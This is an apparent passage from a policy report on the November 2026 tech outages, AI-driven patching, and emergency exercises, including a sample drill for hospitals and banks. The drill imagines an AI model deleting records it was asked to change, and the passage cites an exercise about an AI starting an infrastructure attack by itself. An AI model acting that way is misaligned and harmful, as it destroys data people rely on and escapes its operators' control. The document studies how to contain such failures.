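Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the next day that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to KSL. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 per cent confident that no adversary had caused them. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, reported no sign of malicious activity, according to Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*.

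Two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages appeared to stem from rapid installation of patches, which are updates that close security holes, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The Washington Sun, quoted by the Russian news site The Insider, cited three unnamed sources on a closed briefing for members of Congress. Bank executives and NSA representatives reportedly said there that AI models were finding so many flaws that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle.

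The banks and the NSA knew about their own systems, but they had no special knowledge of Microsoft's servers or the FAA's routers. So their account could be correct about their own systems but wrong about most of the outages. A bank also looks better blaming a large number of urgent patches than blaming an ordinary mistake.

| Organisation | Stated cause | Link to patching flaws found with AI |
|---|---|---|
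| FAA | A router badly installed during the replacement of a copper line | None known. The work was necessary because the old line was due to be discontinued |
| Microsoft | A defect introduced in July and exposed by heavy load | None known. Microsoft says the outage had nothing to do with AI |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | Unnamed sources only |
| NSA | Maintenance, which Clayton linked to a flaw in PHP, a language used to run websites | Clayton confirmed the patching, but accounts differ on how the flaw was found |

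Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the NSA case is the only one an official has publicly tied to AI. It also reports that researchers found the PHP flaw with heavy AI assistance, but the news site The Record reported that it was still unclear whether AI or people had found the flaw.

Evidence that emerged after the hearing mostly supports the officials. Microsoft's final report of 20 November and the testimony of 1 and 2 December attribute the two largest outages to separate technical causes, neither of which involved an urgent security patch. The claim that hurried patching caused "most" of the outages therefore remains conjecture, although hurried patching is a plausible cause for the banks and a fairly well supported one for the NSA.

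Microsoft's report attributes the missing server capacity to planned maintenance, while Lamanna mentions only "an unrelated issue from the previous day". Microsoft normally releases security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, which in November 2026 was two days before the outage. If the servers were offline to receive urgent patches, pressure to patch contributed to the failure, but no public evidence shows that they were.

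### A common cause without a chain of failures

Organisations had more flaws to patch. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). In the same article, Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells AI-based security testing, says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

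Senator Mark Warner argues that this puts pressure on many organisations at once. If he is right, the outages could have a common cause even though none of them triggered another. Similarly, when heavy snow causes separate car crashes across a city, the police could accurately blame each one on a driver's mistake without explaining why there were so many that morning.

Suppose 50 large organisations in a country each make five risky changes a week, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage that makes the news. On average, there would be about one such outage a month, and four or more in the same week would happen about once in 7,500 weeks. Now suppose a wave of newly found flaws forces each organisation to make 25 changes a week with less testing, which doubles the risk of each change. The average would rise to 2.5 outages a week, and about one week in four would have four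 or more.

In this example, the outages are still independent once the pressure has risen, but each organisation's failure rate is higher. The beta-factor model would miss this increase because it counts faults that hit two systems together. A planner who estimated the failure rate in a quiet year would badly underestimate how often a hospital's two AI suppliers would be down at once.

Hurried protection can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare changed its web filter to shield customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change caused errors for about 28 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare handles, and the company took 25 minutes to reverse it. Organisations have long faced emergencies like this, but AI may make them much more frequent.

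The apparent cluster of outages in November 2026 could still be partly due to closer attention. After Microsoft and the FAA had outages on consecutive days, reporters and customers were looking for others, so a bank problem that would normally have been a minor story became part of a national one.

### Evidence that would confirm it

To show that AI-driven patching caused an outage, investigators would have to establish that an AI system found the flaw, that the discovery made a patch urgent, that the organisation shortened its normal tests, and that the patch or its installation caused the failure. For the NSA, public statements support the claims that the patch was urgent and that it was linked to the outage, but they contain little about testing. Nobody has publicly established the full sequence for any of the outages.

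Each organisation's change log could fill most of the gaps. It should show what staff changed before the failure, when they learned of the flaw and which tests they skipped. Investigators could then compare organisations that used the same software but patched at different speeds. If those that patched within a day failed more often than those that waited a week, the evidence for a shared pressure would be much stronger. It would be weaker if organisations that had changed nothing also had more outages than usual.

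Investigators should calculate outages per thousand changes as well as total outages, because a company that makes five times as many changes will have more failures even if it tests each change as carefully as before. If only the number of changes rose, the remedy is to set priorities, but if the failure rate per change rose too, companies are also testing too little.

Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the government to form a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that the outages were routine, and to report by 1 December. An independent check is a good idea, since no single company has much reason to look for links to the others' outages. But intelligence staff are trained to look for an adversary, so the team would also need network engineers and access to the change logs to find a shared maintenance problem.

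### Who coordinated the response

Each organisation mainly repaired its own systems. The FAA stopped traffic under its usual powers, and more than 4,000 aircraft landed without an accident, according to Mullin. L3Harris blocked the two faulty sites, and the FAA switched off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar routers. The FBI's cyber teams looked for signs of an attack from the start.

Nobody appears to have been responsible for comparing the outages as they happened. CISA would be a natural choice, but it had no Senate-confirmed leader and had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. On 18 November, six days after Microsoft's outage began, Mullin was still arranging a call with industry and did not say when it would be or who would join.

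The FAA also had trouble getting information from its contractor. Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over its network logs and said, "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris says that it gave the FAA full access and that officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Whoever is right, the FAA should not have had to negotiate for the logs. A hospital or bank could avoid such a dispute by requiring its AI supplier to send copies of the relevant logs automatically during an outage. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to examine the contractor's work and the FAA's oversight, which he admits was too weak.

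### What the public heard

Microsoft changed its explanation several times. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* recounts that the company first blamed "elevated load", then said that traffic had not risen and that servers had dropped out. Microsoft later pointed to an earlier network upgrade, and finally to the July defect. Early diagnoses are often wrong, but customers are still better off hearing them than hearing nothing. However, the first explanation could have misled a hospital into expecting the problem to pass when traffic fell. A company can avoid this by saying how sure it is of its diagnosis and when it will give its next update.

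The FAA described the flood of data quickly but took until 1 December to give Congress a preliminary root cause. Officials planned a press conference before Thanksgiving but dropped it, according to The Wall Street Journal. JPMorgan Chase told the public little beyond mentioning a software bug.

Officials were right to say early that they had found no evidence of an attack, because people were worried about one. They had less basis for saying on 18 November that the outages were separate, when Duffy was still saying that the precise cause of the ground stop was unknown. "We have found no link so far" would have been more accurate and would not have ruled out Warner's idea of a shared pressure.

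Congress is likely to return to the subject. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, said on 2 December that incoming members felt they had to fix the problem "whatever the cause", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. That attitude could produce useful spending on recovery, but it could also lead Congress to pay for defences against hackers even though the best-documented failures came from a badly installed router and an old software defect.

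### Announcing large updates in advance

Mullin suggested at the hearing that companies warn customers before taking systems offline for large software patches. He described this as a conversation with industry, not a requirement.

Advance notice would have helped little in most of these cases. CrowdStrike sent out new settings every day, so customers would soon have ignored notices about them. Cloudflare's engineers did not think of a permissions change as a large update, and Amazon's failure happened because two automatic programs interfered with each other. Microsoft could have announced its fix in July, but nobody would still have been on alert in November.

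The ground stop is the strongest argument for the proposal. L3Harris was working on a Friday afternoon at a remote site where an earlier attempt had failed. If the FAA had known that, it could have moved the work to the night, as it generally does at major facilities, and had engineers watching the network. The FAA now says it will reconsider the timing of such work at remote sites. Notice could also help the hospital whose AI supplier planned to replace a model overnight, because the hospital could have its printed list ready and put a clerk on the early shift to check the first few dates.

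If a company announced a security patch too openly, attackers would learn that a flaw existed and when defenders would be busy. Companies should therefore give the time, the affected services and the plan for reversing the change, but not describe the flaw. They could send this notice privately to critical customers. An emergency patch might allow only an hour's notice, and a company should not delay fixing a flaw that attackers are already using just to meet a notice period.

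Notices of planned changes would be more useful if someone compared them. On the power grid, reliability coordinators review planned line repairs so that two utilities do not disconnect lines that back each other up. CISA or a financial regulator could do the same for digital services. If a bank's main and backup systems were due for major changes on the same night, the agency could ask one cloud provider to wait a day. The agency would have to protect the schedule as closely as a dependency map.

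Companies could also make fewer urgent changes. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. Some of the others will become dangerous, perhaps quickly now that attackers have AI too, and nobody knows about every attack. But a company that first patches the flaws attackers already use, then those in systems exposed to the internet, can fully test many of the remaining patches.

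## Whether plans and exercises improve the response

Developers, officials and customers with backups all depend on people following written plans under pressure. In Sygnia's survey, having an incident plan was far more common than being confident in carrying it out. The usual remedy is to rehearse, and the federal practices of October 2026 ask developers to run drills. Drills take staff away from other work, so it matters whether they speed up the next response or just make people feel ready.

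### GridEx

E-ISAC, the information-sharing centre run by NERC, has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. The eighth took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise for executives the next day, according to the American Public Power Association. More than 370 organisations took part, 48 per cent more than in 2023. MRO, a regional body that oversees grid reliability, reports that participation by small and medium utilities rose 70 per cent.

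Each organisation takes part from its own offices. Controllers send it "injects", which are invented news such as a failed transformer or a call from the police, and staff respond with their real plans but do not operate real equipment. Preparation takes months. In the timetable that PJM (2025) gave its members, planning began on 29 May. PJM scheduled a snapshot of its grid for the simulation on 4 September and allowed no changes to the injects after 30 September. Contact details were due by 13 October, the companies that own power lines and generators walked through the scenario on 16 October, and everyone tested the phones on 3 November.

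Preparation lets hundreds of organisations take part in GridEx together, but it removes one of the hardest parts of a real incident, which is reaching people who are not expecting it. PJM required operators to be free of other duties during the exercise, and the planners had checked the phones two weeks earlier. The exercise therefore could not test how long it takes to reach a manager on an ordinary Sunday, when two of OpenAI's July alerts came. GridEx is a better test of how organisations work together once they know something is wrong.

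RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) says the 2025 scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats. In one part, drones attacked the switchyard of a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants discovered that federal agencies gave differing guidance on which detection equipment they could legally use, according to Utility Dive. US rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility can generally deal with one only after it has landed. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to identify technology that utilities may use and to say what help they would provide. The exercise was useful here because it revealed legal limits that training cannot remove.

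### Findings that come back

The American Public Power Association reports that NERC published its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, along with improvements for the next exercise in 2027. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* quotes one recommendation, that reliability coordinators and the council through which utilities deal with the government should communicate better in a large emergency.

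The 2023 exercise had produced similar advice about coordination between government and industry. Manny Cancel, who then led E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were useless unless people applied them, and that several companies had begun to do so, according to Daily Energy Insider. This is the organiser's own account, and it does not show whether those companies finished. The industry may have fixed one communication problem by 2025 and found another, or it may have found the same one twice. NERC could settle this by publishing, before each exercise, how many of the previous recommendations had been carried out.

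Findings have recurred over an even longer period in US cyber exercises. The Department of Homeland Security held the first Cyber Storm exercise in February 2006, with more than 100 organisations from five countries and simulated attacks on energy, transport and information technology. The department's report found that players coped fairly well with single attacks, but treated most of them as separate events and struggled to understand the situation across sectors. The Government Accountability Office found in September 2008 that the department had completed 42 of the 66 follow-up activities it had set itself, though it had already run Cyber Storm II.

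The ninth Cyber Storm, in 2024, had more than 2,000 participants and a scenario built around attacks on cloud services. Yet nobody seems to have had the job of comparing the outages of November 2026 as they happened, a weakness similar to one that exercise participants had found 20 years earlier. The exercises may still have made each agency better at handling a single attack. But an exercise can only show that nobody is in charge of something, and someone with a budget then has to appoint a person.

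Britain's financial sector holds a similar exercise, SIMEX, organised with the Bank of England. In November 2018, dozens of firms spent a day with the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority rehearsing their response to a major cyberattack. The Bank's public account describes the sector in general terms and does not give individual firms' times. The record of an earlier exercise, Waking Shark II, is more specific. In November 2013, about 220 people spent an afternoon responding to a simulated attack by a hostile state on the wholesale markets. The report recommended a single industry body to coordinate communications, and reminded firms to tell the police, since a cyberattack is a crime.

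Financial regulators have an advantage over the organisers of Cyber Storm, because they supervise many of the participants and can ask a bank a year later what it has fixed. Grid rules similarly require utilities to test their plans for cyber incidents at least every 15 months and to test their recovery plans more fully every 36 months. MRO notes that GridEx can help them comply. These deadlines guarantee some practice, although a utility could meet them with an easy scenario.

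### Exercises in which AI fails

CISA ran the first US government tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. A few others have followed.

| Exercise | Who took part | Scenario | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 specialists from governments and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | A security incident in an AI system | Material for CISA's playbook on sharing information |
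| CISA, September 2024 | Government and industry specialists | An AI security incident in financial services | The finished playbook, in January 2025 |
| APCERT, a network of Asia-Pacific computer emergency teams, 2025 | Member teams | A ransomware attack involving generative AI | Practice in technical analysis and in contacting other teams |
| RAND's "Robot Insurgency", published in 2025 | People playing senior US officials | A cyberattack on infrastructure that an AI system may have started by itself | The players' choices depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible |

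In most of these exercises, AI is an attacker's target or tool. RAND's exercise comes closest to a control incident, but it covered decisions in the White House, so it could not test whether an engineer could find and stop the agents. None of the four exercises begins with an honest mistake, such as the update that swaps days and months.

Public accounts of exercises held in 2026 are scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the best guide to how many governments have taken part in an exercise. It assessed 24 countries using public evidence up to 31 August. The conference is based in Beijing, and its contributors include Chinese technology companies and foreign academics. Seven countries reached the top two of five tiers for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. Those tiers require a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI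 scenario since 2024, so at least seven had done so.

The true number may be higher. A country that had joined such an exercise would be in the third tier if it had neither signed an agreement to share information about AI risks nor issued joint warnings. The assessors also treated a lack of public evidence as a "no", and governments often keep exercises confidential. The assessors name APCERT's reports as a source, which probably makes Asian and Pacific exercises easier to find than others.

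National exercises are harder to count. About 40 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents, but a country could qualify without ever holding an exercise if it had a plan, had some coordination between agencies and had handled a real incident. In the United States, CISA ran two exercises in 2024.

More importantly, the assessment gives a country credit for taking part, however badly the exercise went. A government whose officials took three hours to find the right phone number would score the same as one that contained the incident in ten minutes. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health, where the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise in April 2026 tested how information and staff moved between countries during an outbreak. An AI version would be more informative if its organizers published how long each transfer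 took.

### Evidence from drills and disasters

The best experimental evidence concerns small teams. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 analysis of debriefs, in which people discuss what they did and how to do it better. Teams and individuals who held a debrief performed about 25 per cent better on average than those who did not. Many of the studies had control groups, so the debriefs probably caused much of the improvement. But the studies generally tested people soon afterwards on the kind of task they had just practised. The benefit may not carry over to a multi-system incident, which could come two years after the exercise and involve strangers from eight companies.

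Studies of real disasters, by contrast, cover the right kind of event, but researchers cannot assign some hospitals to skip exercises beforehand for comparison. After the attack on the Manchester Arena in May 2017, which killed 22 people, Elena Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed staff at hospitals that had treated the injured. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. However, the staff were judging themselves from memory, and the most committed people may have been more likely both to attend exercises and to feel confident.

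The public inquiry into the same attack found that one exercise had not helped. A year earlier, the emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre, and the police were slow to tell the other services that they had declared a terrorist emergency. The police had not fixed this problem by the night of the bombing. The police officer in charge of the initial response was overwhelmed and did not pass on the declaration, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena.

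Researchers have also studied incident command, a standard way of organising a response, developed by California's fire services in the 1970s. One commander, or a small joint command, sets the objectives, and separate sections handle operations, planning, supplies and money. In a 2006 study based largely on search-and-rescue teams, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined its use in nine disasters. They found that it worked best when responders already knew and trusted one another, had trained in the system and were doing familiar work, and less well when new groups and volunteers joined.

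The study had no comparison group of similar disasters without incident command, so it cannot show how much the system improved the results. Jessica Jensen and William Waugh reviewed the wider research in 2014 and found too little of it to support US policymakers' confidence in incident command. The conditions that Buck and colleagues identified are still a useful warning, because an AI developer, a hospital and a card network would meet few of them on the day of an incident. Joint exercises are one of the few ways to meet them beforehand.

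Without better measurements, planners rely on expert opinion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects, but did not put them in the top ten for importance. They seem to think plans would help at low cost but would not be decisive. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environment and sells security assessments. The paper discloses this and was independently reviewed, but the ranking is still a judgement about what should work.

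### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans exist mainly to reassure. A fire service that fights fires every week can base its plan on experience and correct it. But a regulator or the public may demand a plan for a disaster that nobody has experienced. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" because their writers claim a control over events that nobody has shown to be possible. The writers are not necessarily lying. They often make an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by comparing it to a familiar one, as US officials did when they planned for nuclear war as though it were a very large natural disaster.

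One of Clarke's examples is the oil spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. It covered a spill of 200,000 barrels, which the oil companies thought extremely unlikely. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 260,000 barrels there. The barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was unloaded and awaiting repair, and took about 14 hours to arrive instead of the planned five. Clarke argues that such a plan can do more harm than having none, because it helps persuade regulators to permit the hazard. An AI developer's containment plan could do the same if the developer's leaders relied on it to approve a dangerous training run.

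AI incident plans rely heavily on comparisons with cyberattacks, reactor accidents and pandemics, so Clarke's criticism is serious, though it applies to some parts of a plan more than others. Companies restore old software versions all the time, and a plan to roll back a model rests on that experience. Gruetzemacher's most severe class would require shutting down power and communications across several countries to stop an AI system, which nobody has done. Even a carefully written plan for that would be close to a fantasy document. Smaller steps can be fantasies too, such as a promise to revoke credentials that nobody has listed.

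Defenders of planning reply that writing a plan is more valuable than the document itself, because the people writing it meet their counterparts in other organisations and discover what they lack. New York City lost its emergency operations centre, in 7 World Trade Center, on 11 September 2001. Within days, officials set up a new one at a pier on the Hudson, where they had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the response at first hand, attributed much of this recovery to established relationships and to staff who were used to working together.

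New York also had money, large agencies and plenty of willing helpers, so this case alone cannot show how much the relationships contributed. But if planning is valuable for the contacts it creates or the gaps it exposes, an organisation can check for either benefit. It can ring its contacts without warning to see who answers, and it should be able to list the gaps it has closed since the last exercise.

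### A sample exercise with two faults

Suppose a health ministry runs a three-hour exercise for a hospital, a payroll bureau and a bank that all use the same AI model. The model's developer, a cloud company and the national cyber agency also join. About 40 people take part from their own desks, using their usual phones. They know which week the exercise will happen but not which day, and they work on copies of their systems.

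At 9:00 in the exercise, the model starts deleting records it was asked to change. At 9:20, a cloud region fails for an unrelated reason. Only the controllers know that there are two problems, so the outage gives everyone else an obvious but incomplete explanation for the complaints that follow.

| Time | What the players learn | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | A cloud region fails. The developer's error monitor goes blank, and the hospital's second AI supplier stops answering | Developer: does a blank monitor mean pausing the model? |
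| 9:35 | Patients arrive whose appointments have disappeared | Hospital: wait for the cloud to recover, or stop the AI changing records? |
| 9:50 | The payroll bureau, which uses a different cloud region, reports missing payments | Cyber agency: is this one incident or two? |
| 10:10 | The cloud company offers to restore service in 15 minutes by moving traffic to another region | Developer and cloud company: accept, although thousands of waiting requests will then reach the faulty model? |
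| 10:25 | The executive who can withdraw a model version is on a flight | Developer: who decides instead? |
| 10:45 | The bank warns that a full shutdown would end its fraud checks | Government official: order a full shutdown, or only block the model from changing records? |

The payroll bureau's report is the best clue, because a failure in somebody else's cloud region cannot explain it. The offer at 10:10 is a trap, because accepting it would repair the visible fault but make the hidden one worse. The players should block the model from changing records before letting the cloud company move the traffic.

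The controllers time four things. An exercise can measure the first much better than a real incident can, because the controllers know exactly when the fault began. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The model deletes its first record | A player reports that the model has a fault separate from the cloud failure | 65 minutes | 40 minutes |
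| Time to reach the person with authority | Detection | Someone who can withdraw the model answers and takes the decision | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to contain | That person takes the decision | No copy of the model can change a record | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to restore service by other means | The model deletes its first record | A receptionist can correctly book a patient without the model | 150 minutes | 60 minutes |

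Leaving a message does not stop the second clock. Before stopping the third, the controllers send a test request to each copy of the model to check that it is blocked, rather than taking the developer's word for it. The fourth runs separately from the others because a hospital can start using its printed list long before anyone has contained the fault.

The model keeps deleting records for 160 minutes in the first run and 80 minutes in the second. If it deletes three a minute, the players save 240 records. Half of the 80 minutes saved comes from reaching the right person sooner, which the developer might have achieved simply by naming a deputy.

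The ministry should also run a version in which the cloud region fails and the model works normally. If the players shut down the model then too, their quick response when the model was at fault came partly from a habit of blaming AI.

### Telling practice from memory

The second run might be faster only because the players remember the first. Changing the fault between runs would help. For example, the model might alter payments instead of deleting appointments, and the clue might come from the bank. Reaching the person with authority faster would probably still be a real improvement, since that depends more on the phone list and the deputy than on guessing the scenario. Faster detection would be less convincing evidence of improvement.

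The ministry could learn much more by comparing organisations. It could choose 20 of 40 hospitals at random to do the exercise this year, and give all 40 the same surprise test six months later. The other 20 would do the exercise after the test, so no hospital would go without it for long. If the hospitals' times had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the comparison would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 27 minutes. It would probably miss an improvement of ten minutes. To detect that, the ministry would need about 140 hospitals in each group.

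A surprise test is still a simulation, but the ministry would have a record of which hospitals had practised. A later outage like Microsoft's would then test those hospitals and the ones that hadn't practised on the same day.
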